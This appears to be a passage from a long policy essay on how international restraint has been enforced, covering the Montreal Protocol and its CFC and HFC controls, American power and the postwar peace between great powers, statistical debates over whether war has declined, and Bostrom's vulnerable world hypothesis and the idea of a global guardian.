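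A trade ban also has to be believable, since members give up trade as well. Here they had a good reason to carry it out, because without a ban, chemical companies could have moved their factories to non-members and kept selling to everyone, a danger that *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* also notes. The treaty closed another gap by limiting consumption (production plus imports minus exports) as well as production. In Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (2009), Barrett explains that this made it less profitable to stay outside the treaty.

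Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that strong trade restrictions in a climate treaty may lack credibility and legitimacy. CFCs were a narrow group of man-made chemicals produced by a few companies that were also well placed to sell the replacements. Almost every economic activity produces greenhouse gases, so a trade ban like the ozone agreement's would disrupt far more trade and give its targets more reason to retaliate.

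### Payments to India and China, and the Russian problem

The trade ban was a weak threat against countries that could make their own CFCs. India and China had huge home markets and could have supplied other non-members, creating a rival trading bloc. By one estimate, the two would account for a third of world CFC consumption by 2008. An Indian diplomat told Benedick that ozone was a "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution". When negotiations on the London changes began in 1989, Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela were the only major CFC users in the developing world that had joined.

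Money brought in the others. The London meeting created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich members pay the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. Donors and recipients have equal numbers of seats on its executive committee, and if the committee votes, a decision needs a majority of each group. According to DeSombre, China joined at once, and India and Brazil followed in 1992. By early 1999 the fund had received more than $847 million.

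The fund did more than any other measure to bring in the largest developing countries, but the United States initially opposed it, fearing that developing countries would demand the same in every later environmental treaty. The Americans dropped their opposition shortly before the London meeting. Rich countries share the fund's cost under a United Nations formula, so these payments for restraint come from a group of states rather than one dominant state. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) points out that rich countries could afford such payments because ending CFC production was worth so much more to them than it cost.

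Paying countries for restraint also gave them a reason to increase production first. They could legally do so during their ten-year delay, and they expected the fund to pay for closing the new factories later. In 1996 China applied for money to convert one halon plant while it was building others. The committee disallowed such funding and refused to pay for converting or closing any plant built after August 1995.

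Russia was a different problem because it already belonged to the treaty. After the Soviet collapse it could not meet the 1996 deadline for industrialised countries to stop making CFCs. In 1995 the other members accepted that Russia would be late, asked for a timetable and regular data, and limited where it could export the chemicals, over its objection. International donors made aid for the switch away from CFCs conditional on Russian reporting, and ten governments, including the United States, later helped pay to close the factories. Production ended in 2000, about five years late.

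Harsher treatment might have driven Russia out of the treaty, leaving it free to keep producing CFCs. But leniency also had a drawback. DeSombre reports that investigators traced much of the black market in CFCs to Russian production, and that at some American ports CFCs ranked second only to narcotics in the value of goods smuggled. The American tax on CFCs, which reached $5.35 a pound for the most common types in 1995, encouraged companies to adopt substitutes but also made smuggling profitable. DeSombre expected the illegal market to shrink as old car air conditioners wore out, and considered it a smaller danger than a refusal by large developing countries to stop production.

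### The illegal CFC-11 from eastern China

The most serious known violation came to light in May 2018. Scientists at the American government's National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere, a gas once widely used to make foam, was falling much more slowly than it should. Annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter, after 2012, although every country had reported ending production by 2010. Air samples suggested that the new source was in eastern Asia.

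The Environmental Investigation Agency, a private campaign group with offices in London and Washington, then contacted Chinese foam companies. Eighteen companies in ten provinces told its investigators that they used CFC-11, mainly because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 an international team published measurements from stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma. They attributed 40 to 60 percent of the global increase to eastern China, mostly to Shandong and Hebei provinces. Nobody has located all the rest, because few stations can trace emissions to a region and large parts of the world have none nearby.

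China's government came under pressure from several sides. The discovery drew worldwide press attention, and in November 2018 the treaty's members, meeting in Ecuador, asked for more information about the emissions and their causes. China had taken money from the Multilateral Fund to close its CFC industry, so the fund's committee had grounds to ask how China was checking compliance. Chinese authorities inspected more than a thousand companies, closed illegal production sites and prosecuted offenders. Between 2018 and 2019 global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes, to roughly their level before the increase. Eastern China accounted for about 60 percent of the fall.

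No country imposed trade sanctions on China over CFC-11. The United States was raising tariffs on Chinese goods at the time, but for other reasons. The main American contribution was NOAA's monitoring, while stations in South Korea and Japan identified the region the emissions came from. China had its own reasons to act, since local companies were breaking Chinese law and the government was already campaigning against industrial pollution. Stopping them also cost little, because foam makers had legal substitutes. The episode is good evidence that exposing a violation can restore compliance without threats from a hegemon when the government has little interest in defending the violation. It would be a poor guide if the government itself had ordered the secret production. Even in this case, the violation lasted about six years before anyone reported it.

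### Kigali and the American position today

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) replaced CFCs in many refrigerators and air conditioners. They do not harm the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. In October 2016 the members agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to reduce them under the same treaty. Most rich countries must cut their use by 85 percent by 2036. China and most developing countries had to freeze theirs in 2024, and India and several other hot countries have until 2028. The Obama administration pushed strongly for the agreement. It provides for a ban on HFC trade with countries that have not joined it, starting in 2033.

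The Kigali Amendment took effect in January 2019 without the United States. The European Union had already joined, and China and India joined in 2021. The US Senate approved it only in September 2022, by 69 votes to 27. This is evidence that the treaty could develop without American participation, though other governments may have expected Washington to join eventually. American law was also moving in the same direction, as President Trump had signed an act in December 2020 requiring an 85 percent reduction. As with CFCs, manufacturers with substitutes to sell supported the rule because it would create customers for them.

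The ozone layer is recovering slowly. The treaty's scientific panel estimated in its 2022 assessment that, if countries keep their current policies, ozone will return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The panel also expected the Kigali Amendment to prevent 0.3 to 0.5 degrees Celsius of warming by 2100.

In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations and agreements, including the United Nations climate convention but not the Montreal Protocol. His administration has, however, proposed delaying some of the domestic deadlines for replacing HFCs in new equipment.

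American funding for the ozone agreement is less secure than American membership in it. Members set the Multilateral Fund's budget at $965 million for 2024 to 2026, and the United States contributes about a fifth, more than any other country. Congress has to approve the payments each year, and the administration has cut foreign aid and contributions to the United Nations. If the United States stopped paying, the other donors would have to contribute roughly a quarter more to make up the loss. If they did not, developing countries that depend on the fund could argue that they no longer had the means to meet their deadlines.

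## American power and the absence of great-power war since 1945

Unlike the ozone agreement, peace between the great powers has no text, list of members or way to measure compliance, so it is harder to say what the restraint consists of or who upheld it. People who credit the United States with "postwar stability" usually combine three claims: that American allies have rarely fought one another, that the American and Soviet blocs never fought a large war directly, and that wars between states were uncommon for about three decades after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. American dominance might explain one of these without explaining the others, because Washington had great influence over its allies and very little over the Soviet bloc.

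### Why American allies rarely fight each other

France and Germany fought three wars between 1870 and 1945 and have fought none since. In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist G. John Ikenberry attributes this kind of peace to how the strongest state behaves after winning a great war. Weaker states fear that the winner will either dominate them or abandon them. The winner can ease both fears by joining institutions that limit its own freedom, which Ikenberry calls strategic restraint. The weaker states then accept its leadership, and the resulting order may last after its lead has shrunk. Through NATO, the United States committed itself to defending Europe and gave its allies regular chances to influence American policy. Ikenberry thinks a democracy can bind itself more convincingly than a dictatorship, because foreign governments can follow its debates and lobby its officials.

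These limits were fairly loose. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over French and German objections, and no institution stopped it. When a state stays within limits it has accepted, it is hard to tell whether they restrain it or it has not yet wanted to exceed them.

In *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2009), David Lake, another political scientist, describes the relationship as an exchange in which the dominant state provides protection and order, and its subordinates recognise its right to give certain commands. Lake measures this authority with four indicators. The two security indicators are how many American troops a country hosts relative to its population and how many alliances it has with states that are not also American allies. Many troops and few independent alliances indicate strong American authority. The two economic indicators are whether the country ties its currency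 to the dollar and how much it depends on trade with the United States compared with other great powers.

Lake found that countries with higher scores spent less of their income on defence, were more open to trade and were more likely to join American-led wars. This fits his idea of an exchange, but the measures are ambiguous. A country may spend little on defence because it accepts American authority or because it wants Washington to pay. Troop numbers also reflect how much danger a country faces.

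American allies have sometimes fought each other, as El Salvador and Honduras did in 1969 and Argentina and Britain did in 1982. American pressure over Cyprus worked once and then failed. In 1964 President Johnson warned Turkey that if it invaded the island and the Soviet Union responded, NATO might not protect Turkey. Turkey held back, but it invaded ten years later, and a three-year American arms embargo did not make it leave.

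Democracy is the main rival explanation for peace among the allies. Patrick McDonald's *Great Powers, Hierarchy, and Endogenous Regimes* (2015) found that the statistical link between democracy and peace largely disappears once the analysis accounts for great powers' dominance over other states. The Soviet bloc provides some support for this finding. Its members were not democracies, yet they rarely fought one another, although Soviet troops invaded Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. Armenia and Azerbaijan went to war as Soviet control collapsed. Most of Moscow's former allies in central Europe stayed at peace, but many soon joined NATO, so they quickly had a new powerful protector or the hope of one.

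### How Washington stopped Britain at Suez

The Suez crisis of 1956 is probably the clearest case of the United States forcing a major ally to stop a war. In July the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal, in which Britain and France had large interests. Israel invaded Egypt on 29 October under a secret plan with Britain and France, which began bombing two days later and landed troops on 5 November. President Eisenhower had opposed the use of force and was furious, partly because the attack distracted attention from the Soviet invasion of Hungary.

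Britain was vulnerable because it had promised to keep the pound at $2.80. When investors feared that the pound would fall, they sold it, and Britain had to spend its dollar reserves to buy it back. The reserves fell by about $279 million in November. Britain needed to borrow from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), but the United States would not support a loan until Britain agreed to a ceasefire and then to withdraw. The United States also held back emergency oil supplies, which Britain needed because the fighting had blocked the canal.

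Britain accepted a ceasefire on 6 November and announced its withdrawal on 3 December. A week later the IMF approved $1.3 billion in support. James Boughton, the IMF's historian, notes in *Northwest of Suez* (2000) that France had arranged its own IMF credit before the invasion. France was therefore less exposed to financial pressure and more willing to continue, but it could not easily fight on without Britain. Moscow had also threatened London and Paris with rockets. The financial pressure probably mattered more, since Harold Macmillan, the British finance minister, had supported the invasion and turned against it when he saw the financial losses.

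Suez meets most of the tests for enforcement, because Britain wanted the war, faced a specific threat and gave way within days. But the threat worked too late to prevent the attack, because Macmillan had wrongly expected Eisenhower to tolerate it. Suez is also only indirect evidence about peace among allies, since Egypt was not an ally. It shows that Washington could stop an ally's war when it chose to.

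### The American attempt to leave Europe

*Stuck Onshore* documents that Washington spent much of the first postwar decade trying to withdraw from Europe. In April 1949 a senator asked Secretary of State Dean Acheson whether NATO would require a more or less permanent American force there. Acheson answered with "a clear and absolute 'No.'" Eisenhower, NATO's first supreme commander before he became president, wrote that the whole project would have failed if the troops were not home in ten years.

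The Europeans were supposed to build an army that could hold off the Soviet Union. France planned to increase its forces on the continent from five divisions to twenty by the end of 1953. Even so, American analysts expected the continental allies to have only about 10 percent as much artillery as the Soviet Union and its satellites, and about 30 percent as many armoured vehicles. The analysts thought West Germany could support a million soldiers, so America's departure from Europe depended on rearming West Germany.

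French and West German leaders feared that rearming West Germany would provoke a Soviet attack, because the new army would take years to build and Moscow would have a reason to strike before it was ready. In October 1950 France proposed a European army in which Germans would serve in units of no more than about a thousand men. A former French defence minister later acknowledged that the aim had been to prevent German rearmament. Adenauer then slowed the talks by demanding an end to the Allied occupation regime. The French parliament rejected the European army in August 1954, by 319 votes to 264.

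West Germany joined NATO the next year instead, and American commanders gained more control over its forces. Soviet leaders found this easier to tolerate than an independent European army, because American troops would also restrain the Germans. The United States did not give up its plans to withdraw until the early 1960s, as part of the wider settlement over Germany and Berlin.

French fear of a powerful Germany explains the failure better than allied free riding, since France did build up its forces. However, French officials sometimes exaggerated this fear to avoid provoking Moscow. If the fear was partly real, American troops helped to keep peace among the allies by making German rearmament less alarming to France. The episode also complicates the view that restraint depended on American enforcement. The allies believed Washington's threat to abandon them if they did not take over their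 own defence, but they still got the American protection they wanted.

### Why the two blocs did not fight

American dominance over its own bloc cannot by itself explain the peace with the Soviet bloc. Washington could block a loan to Britain, but the Soviet Union did not depend on American credit, fuel or protection. It had a very large army and, from 1949, its own nuclear weapons. American control over West Germany and Soviet control over East Germany each removed a possible cause of war, but no higher authority could punish either superpower for attacking the other.

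Nuclear deterrence is the most familiar explanation. Suppose a government would gain 10 from a successful attack and lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. If there is a 1 percent chance that the attack leads to nuclear war, the expected loss is 10 and the expected gain is just under 10, so the attack is not worthwhile. Even a doubtful threat can therefore deter an attack, as Healey, the British defence minister, recognised. But relying on deterrence is dangerous because the risk accumulates over repeated crises. After fifty crises with a 1 percent risk each, the chance of at least one nuclear war would be about 40 percent.

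Deterrence explains the early years less well. China sent a large army against American forces in Korea in late 1950, though it had no nuclear weapons and the United States did. Soviet pilots fought American pilots there, and both governments kept quiet about it to avoid a wider war. John Mueller argued in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) that memories of the Second World War would have kept the superpowers from fighting even without nuclear weapons. Nobody can test this directly, but leaders on both sides had seen how destructive a conventional war could be.

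In his 1986 essay *The Long Peace*, the historian John Lewis Gaddis attributed much of the postwar peace to the division of power between two states. Such a system is fairly simple to manage. Each power watches one main rival, and neither depends so heavily on any ally that a defection would upset the balance. China's break with Moscow and France's withdrawal from NATO's command, for example, did not start a war. Gaddis also credited nuclear weapons, as well as spy satellites that made a surprise attack harder to prepare. The superpowers also gradually learned informal rules, such as respecting each other's spheres of influence and avoiding direct combat.

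The Korean War may have helped teach these rules. Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, in *After the Hemoclysm*, draw on historians who consider the war a turning point. North Korea tried to conquer the South, American-led forces then tried to take the North, and both attempts ended in disaster. The war led to an arms race and much larger American commitments abroad, but it also showed that the great powers could keep a war limited. O'Hanlon notes in *A vision and policy agenda for a safer world* that the superpowers later set up hotlines to manage tensions and agreed to respect each other's early warning systems.

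Trade is a poor explanation for the peace between the blocs because they traded so little. Gaddis thought this independence helped keep the peace, since it gave them fewer things to quarrel over. Trade may have done more to keep the peace inside the Western bloc, but it failed to prevent war in 1914, when Britain and Germany were major trading partners.

A norm against conquest may have removed another common reason for war. States outlawed aggressive war in a 1928 pact, and the United Nations Charter of 1945 prohibits the use of force against another state's territory. Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro estimate in *The Internationalists* (2017) that an average state's yearly chance of suffering a conquest fell from 1.33 percent before 1928 to 0.17 percent after 1948, or from about once in 75 years to once in nearly 600. But Dan Altman's 2020 research found that while attempts to take whole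 countries became rare, states continued to seize small pieces of territory quickly and dare the victim to respond.

It is unclear how far the norm against conquest depended on the United States. Tanisha Fazal argues in *State Death* (2007) that American support did much to uphold it, and American forces led the coalition that reversed Iraq's annexation of Kuwait. But many smaller states had their own reasons to defend a rule that protected their borders. The norm was weaker inside the superpowers' spheres of influence, where both overthrew governments without annexing their territory.

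Great powers have avoided war with each other for decades without a hegemon or nuclear weapons. After the Napoleonic Wars, the Concert of Europe, a system of consultation among the main powers, helped to prevent war between them for about four decades. The great powers of Europe also avoided fighting each other from 1871 to 1914. The present peace, counted from the Korean armistice to 2026, has lasted 73 years, longer than either earlier period. But those periods ended in the Crimean War and the First World War, so a long peace among several powers can still break down.

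By the definitions used so far, the peace between the blocs was free cooperation, because no dominant state imposed it. But the restraint was conditional and backed by a threat of annihilation, which is much harsher than the word "free" suggests.

### One superpower after 1991

William Wohlforth argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) that American dominance after the Soviet collapse made peace more likely. Great powers often fight over which of them should lead, especially when each can believe it would win. The American lead in wealth, technology and military strength was now so large that no state could reasonably hope to overtake the United States by war. Other major powers also had less reason to fear one another, because Washington could discourage local rivalries. Wohlforth expected the arrangement to last, since any challenger in Europe or Asia would alarm its neighbours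 before it could threaten America.

Nuno Monteiro's *Unrest Assured* (2011) argues that a world with one dominant state is prone to conflict. By his count, the United States was at war for 13 of the 22 years after the Cold War. That period made up less than a tenth of American history but more than a quarter of the country's time at war. A dominant state has no equal to restrain it, and weaker states that resist it have no great power to protect them. They may then arm themselves or refuse its demands, and the dominant state may attack. If it withdraws from a region instead, Monteiro expects more fighting among the states there.

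Both arguments can be right because they concern different wars. Monteiro points out that war between great powers is impossible by definition when there is only one. Wohlforth's claim is more interesting when applied to major powers such as Russia, China, India and Japan, which did not fight one another during those two decades. Monteiro's count shows how this peace harmed weaker states outside American protection, which suggests that a dominant state may enforce restraint on others while showing little itself.

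If American power caused the peace, a smaller American military effort should have led to more war. Christopher Fettweis tested this in *Free Riding or Restraint?* (2011) and returned to the question in *Unipolarity, Hegemony, and the New Peace* (2017). By 1998 the United States was spending about $100 billion less a year on defence than in 1990, after inflation, a cut of about a quarter. Conflict around the world declined anyway, and it continued to decline when American spending rose again after 2001. Fettweis concluded that the peace did not depend on American military effort and probably had other causes, including changes in how people regard war.

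Supporters of American leadership can reply that spending is the wrong measure. Stephen Brooks, Ikenberry and Wohlforth argue in *Don't Come Home, America* (2012) that alliances and forces stationed abroad discourage regional rivalry. Through the 1990s Washington kept these alliances, began to expand NATO, and kept about 100,000 troops in Europe. The Soviet collapse also widened America's lead over its rivals while its spending fell. If America had more power than it needed to deter a war, cutting its military budget by a quarter would have made no difference.

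Fettweis's test therefore counts against the idea that each extra dollar of American defence spending brings more peace, but it cannot show what would have happened without the alliances. Russia's wars suggest that the alliances may have deterred some attacks. Russia invaded Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014 and 2022, and neither country had an American promise of defence. It has not invaded Estonia, Latvia or Lithuania, which are much weaker than Ukraine but belong to NATO. Part of the difference may be that Russian leaders wanted Ukraine more.

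### Whether the long peace could be luck

All these explanations assume that something changed after 1945, but war is so irregular that a long quiet period might be chance. According to *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025), the deadliest interstate war since 1823 killed more than 16 million soldiers, while the median war killed about 7,900. When a few wars account for most of the deaths, several decades without one is weak evidence that such wars have become less likely.

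Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, studied 95 wars that began between 1823 and 2003. Their sizes follow a power law. Among wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths, a war at least ten times as deadly is only about 3.4 times rarer. Clauset defined large wars as the deadliest quarter, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths.

| Years in which the wars began | Large wars | Average time between them |
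|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| 1914–1939 only | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

Clauset then simulated histories in which nothing had changed, keeping the dates of the 95 wars and drawing each war's size at random from the historical record. Sixty-two percent of the simulations contained a stretch of at least 64 years with no more than five large wars, so by this measure the long peace is unremarkable. He estimated that it would have to continue for about another century before anyone could confidently distinguish it from luck. If nothing has changed, the chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War in any hundred years is 43 percent.

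His test is lenient because the quiet stretch can fall anywhere in the simulated history. A simpler calculation with his numbers covers only the years after 1939. If each of the 24 large wars was equally likely to begin in any of the 181 years, the chance that five or fewer would begin in the last 64 years is about 10 percent. That is suggestive but falls short of the usual standard for ruling out chance. Clauset accepts that there may have been a change, but thinks it cannot have been dramatic.

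Bear Braumoeller's *Only the Dead* (2019) also found no general decline in war. Reiter (2020), in *Only the Dead and the Future of War*, summarises its main result as no clear trend in the frequency of interstate war since 1816, with Western Europe after 1945 as a partial exception. But Braumoeller thought politics made some difference. According to Social Science Space, he wrote in 2022 that members of the same international order rarely fight one another, while friction between orders often causes conflict. This is broadly consistent with a peace among American allies that does not extend to America's rivals.

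Others have found a change in much the same data. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, used a list of 95 interstate wars from the same source as Clauset's. They modelled the full range of battle deaths instead of concentrating on the largest wars, and found 1950 to be the most likely turning point. An earlier analysis by Hjort had pointed to 1965. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2020), in *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths*, searched for any number of changes and found them in the nineteenth century, around the two world wars and near the end of the Cold War.

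The choice of data matters as well. The list Clauset used, from the Correlates of War project, includes early wars only between states that Britain or France recognised. Spagat and colleagues point out that it therefore shows no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913. They used a broader list of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011. Before 1951, about 1.34 wars began each year. At that rate, about 82 would have begun in the next 61 years, but only 49 did. The probability of so few by chance is below 1 in 10,000.

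That is strong evidence that conventional wars became less frequent, but it does not settle whether the largest ones did. When Spagat and colleagues counted only wars above the median size, the probability rose to about 3 percent, and for much larger wars the evidence was ambiguous. They also showed that their test had less than an even chance of detecting a 30 percent fall in the rate of wars above the median size, so a failure to find a change is weak evidence that there was none. The broader list includes many colonial wars, so part of the decline probably reflects the end of colonial conquest.

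Fazal objects that counting deaths may exaggerate the decline in war because doctors now save many soldiers who would once have died. Spagat and colleagues accept that this effect is real but regard better medicine as part of the reason battle deaths fell.

Even if 1950 were certainly a turning point, the cause would still be unclear. NATO, the Soviet bomb and the Korean War all date from 1949 or 1950, so American protection, nuclear deterrence and fear of another limited war took effect at about the same time. The statistics cannot separate them.

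### War and American commitment in 2025 and 2026

In July 2020 Reiter wrote that the world had gone seventeen years without an interstate war, with the arguable exception of the fighting between Russia and Ukraine. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine ended that period. According to Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), a widely used count of armed conflict, the number of conflicts between states rose from two in 2023 to eight in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946. Conflicts involving at least one state rose from 61 in 2024 to 65 in 2025, also a record. Organised violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025, or more than 255,000 according to Rustad's *Conflict trends* (2026).

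Uppsala counts a conflict once fighting has killed 25 people in a year, whereas the Correlates of War project requires 1,000 battle deaths for a war, so some of the eight conflicts were short and small by historical standards. *Global trends in armed conflict*, from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, counts only six, up from three in 2024. The war between Russia and Ukraine accounted for about 62 percent of all battle deaths in Uppsala's data. None of the eight was a direct war between great powers.

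Small conflicts can still become large ones. Clauset and colleagues found that civil wars tend to become less intense once they are very deadly, but that wars between states carry a persistent risk of further escalation. A rise from two conflicts to eight gives more opportunities for escalation.

The Uppsala researchers wrote that the record supported those who see the end of "Pax Americana", the peace associated with American leadership. One of them, Therese Pettersson, was more cautious when asked about President Trump, saying that the data could not establish a direct causal link with American policy and that the rise had begun before his administration (Bartlett, 2026, *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII*). The number of interstate conflicts had already doubled in 2024, before Trump returned to office, which supports her caution.

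The list of conflicts also fits poorly with a simple story of American retreat. Israel, which depends heavily on American arms, fought in three of them, against Iran, Syria and Yemen. The United States and Britain fought Yemen's Houthis in another. The remaining four were between Russia and Ukraine, India and Pakistan, Thailand and Cambodia, and Afghanistan and Pakistan. The much larger American and Israeli war with Iran in 2026 also seems to fit Monteiro's account of an unrestrained power better than an account of American withdrawal.

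American pressure still had some effect on other countries' wars. Reiter credits American mediation with calming India and Pakistan in 1999 and 2002. In May 2025 they stopped fighting after four days, and Trump claimed credit, though India denied that he had mediated. That July he threatened to suspend trade talks with Thailand and Cambodia unless they stopped fighting. The threat led to a ceasefire within days, but it didn't settle the border dispute that had caused the war, and fighting resumed in December.

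Reduced American commitment has so far led America's allies to build up their arms and talk more about nuclear weapons, but not to fight each other. Most American troops in Europe remain there, so this is only a weak test of whether the allies would stay at peace without the United States. The United States itself also threatened to take Greenland, and Ikenberry's theory depends on allies not having to fear such threats from it.

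A full withdrawal might have different effects in Europe and Asia. *Stuck Onshore* suggests that the larger European countries could now take over their own defence, because Russia is too weak to stop them from rearming in the way the Soviet Union might have stopped West Germany. South Korea and Taiwan would be in more danger. They are close to China, whose growing forces could make it hard for American help to reach them, and China would have a reason to pressure them before they finished arming.

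## Whether the record supports a global guardian or only limited leadership

The cases differ in who enforced restraint, whom the rule spared and how long restraint lasted.

| Case | Who enforced, and on whom | Means | Who was exempt | How complete | Did it outlast the pressure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan | The United States, on its allies | Threats to protection, loans and reactor fuel, with promises to stay | Britain and France | No bombs | Partly; South Korea and Taiwan relapsed |
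| The NPT | The United States and the Soviet Union, on most other states | Aid, export controls, sanctions and sometimes force | The five recognised nuclear powers and, in practice, Israel | Nine nuclear-armed states | Unknown, because the pressure never stopped |
| Sweden | Nobody directly, though American policy made a bomb less convenient | Fuel prices and access to missiles | – | No bomb | Yes |
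| Argentina and Brazil | Each other | Joint inspections | Neither | No bombs | Yes; it began after American threats had failed |
| South Africa | Nobody directly, though sanctions isolated it | Lost trade, loans and recognition | – | Six bombs dismantled | Yes |
| The landmine ban | Members, on one another | Publicity and criticism | States that never joined, including the United States, China and Russia | 161 members, few of them near Russia | There was little pressure; five members left when they feared attack |
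| The ozone agreement | The United States at first, then all members | Trade limits and payments | Nobody, though poorer countries had ten more years | Almost complete | Yes, so far |
| Peace among American allies | The United States, on its allies | Credit, arms and protection | The United States | A few wars, such as Argentina against Britain | Unknown, because most of the troops remain |
| Peace between the blocs | Each superpower, on the other | Nuclear retaliation | Neither, though both fought weaker states | No large direct war since the early 1950s | Unknown, because the threat remains |

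No single power in these cases held everyone, itself included, to the same rule, and the rules about weapons tended to exempt whoever enforced them. American pressure mattered most where the target depended on the United States, and it did little against North Korea. Where restraint outlasted the pressure, it usually required little sacrifice by then, or the states concerned could check on one another.

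### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The case for a guardian depends on future technology as well as on history. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck, and it cannot put a ball back.

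In his main example, anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with a battery, some glass and a metal object. A real nuclear bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are hard to make. In the imagined world, governments could close physics departments, confiscate glass and search homes, but they would probably still lose many cities, because among billions of people some would want to destroy one. American nonproliferation policy would have been almost useless there, because it relied on bomb materials being scarce and on dealing with governments that had something to lose.

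Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features. States cannot watch their populations closely enough to stop nearly every attempt at a serious crime. The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. And motives vary widely, so many people and governments follow their own interests and a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of humanity, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. The two world wars and the influenza pandemic of 1918 together killed less than half that share of humanity.

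He describes four ways in which the world could be vulnerable:

- Mass destruction could become easy for individuals or small groups, as with the battery bomb (type 1).
- Powerful states could have strong incentives to cause it (type 2a), for example if whoever launched nuclear missiles first could escape retaliation.
- Many people could each gain from a slightly harmful act, and the harm could add up to a disaster (type 2b). Burning fossil fuels would be like this if the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide.
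- A technology that everyone considered safe could have a hidden flaw (type 0), such as a physics experiment that unexpectedly destroyed the planet.

Bostrom thinks stopping all technological progress would itself be a catastrophe, though he favours slowing the most dangerous research. Changing people's motives would help little against type 1 vulnerabilities, where a technology makes mass destruction easy. Suppose a thousand people would use such a technology, and nobody knows how many it would take to cause a catastrophe, but the number is equally likely to be between 1 and 10, 10 and 100, or 100 and 1,000. Halving the number of willing users would reduce the risk only from 100 percent to about 90.

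He concludes that a general solution would need much stronger policing and global governance. As an extreme form of policing, he imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, with software checking for signs of dangerous work. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output. Domestic surveillance would not stop a government that had its own reasons to strike first or to keep polluting, so some authority would also have to compel states. For example, it could order them to dismantle all their nuclear weapons, and could inspect them as closely as necessary.

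For his hypothesis, Bostrom writes, that authority could be a single superpower rather than a world government, provided it could impose emergency measures on the rest of the world. The United States has never been that strong, since it could not have overruled the Soviet Union and cannot overrule Russia or China today. Bostrom leaves open whether his hypothesis is true, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He offers it as one reason for stronger policing and governance, to weigh against other considerations such as the risk of tyranny.

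*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) describes the most powerful kind of guardian. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. A guardian could be weaker. An agency that could enforce one ban on every state would be a guardian, but not a singleton if its members could vote to abolish it.

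### From past enforcement to a guardian

Bostrom does not base his case on the history of American enforcement, but someone who does could combine the two in this way:

1. Most past restraint needed an enforcer.
2. The enforcer had to be a single state much stronger than those it restrained.
3. Some future technologies will require far more complete restraint, including by the strongest states.
4. Neither free cooperation nor an ordinary hegemon can produce restraint that complete.
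5. A guardian could produce it without becoming a worse danger itself.

Therefore, humanity needs a guardian.

The claim that most past restraint needed an enforcer is perhaps half right. It fits South Korea and Taiwan much better than Argentina and Brazil. Deudney (2024) points out in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security* that a large and growing number of states could build a bomb with reasonable effort but have renounced it. If only threats held them back, enforcement should have become harder as more states became capable. But many of these states are under American protection, so it is unclear how freely they hold back.

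The claim that enforcement requires a single, much stronger state is weaker. Two rivals enforced the NPT, and the ozone agreement's members jointly limited trade with outsiders. Even if every enforced rule did need a dominant state behind it, different states could enforce different rules.

The argument for a global guardian depends mostly on the claim that restraint must be more complete. Past cases can hardly confirm this claim, because none involved a black ball. Suppose twenty states want a weapon and an enforcer has a 95 percent chance of stopping each one. On average one state gets the weapon, which is a good result if the world can live with one more armed state. If a single failure would be catastrophic, the same enforcer is not nearly good enough, because its chance of stopping all twenty is only about 36 percent. To reduce the risk of any failure to 1 percent, it would need a 99.95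 percent chance of stopping each state.

Whether someone has reason to want a guardian depends mainly on whether they expect a technology like that, not on whether past restraint was free or enforced by the United States. History therefore matters mainly to the fourth claim, that lesser arrangements will fall short.

Bostrom's main evidence for that claim is the failure of nuclear disarmament. Both superpowers accepted that a crisis or an accident could annihilate them, and the world spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear weapons, yet decades of effort produced what he considers only limited disarmament. He also finds the record on climate change discouraging, but acknowledges that the ozone agreement succeeded. He suggests narrower measures that need no guardian, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that laboratories would not need their own machines. These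 would cover only some dangers, but biotechnology is among the fields he worries about most.

The enforcement reading of history counts more against the hope that free cooperation will be enough. If a hegemon produced most of the past restraint, humanity has fewer examples of free cooperation than it seems. Suppose someone starts with even odds on whether states of similar power can cooperate against serious dangers, and each free success is twice as likely if they can as if they cannot. Ten free successes would raise the odds that they can to about a thousand to one. But if a hegemon produced eight of the ten, and would have done so whether or not such states can cooperate, only two count and the odds are four to one.

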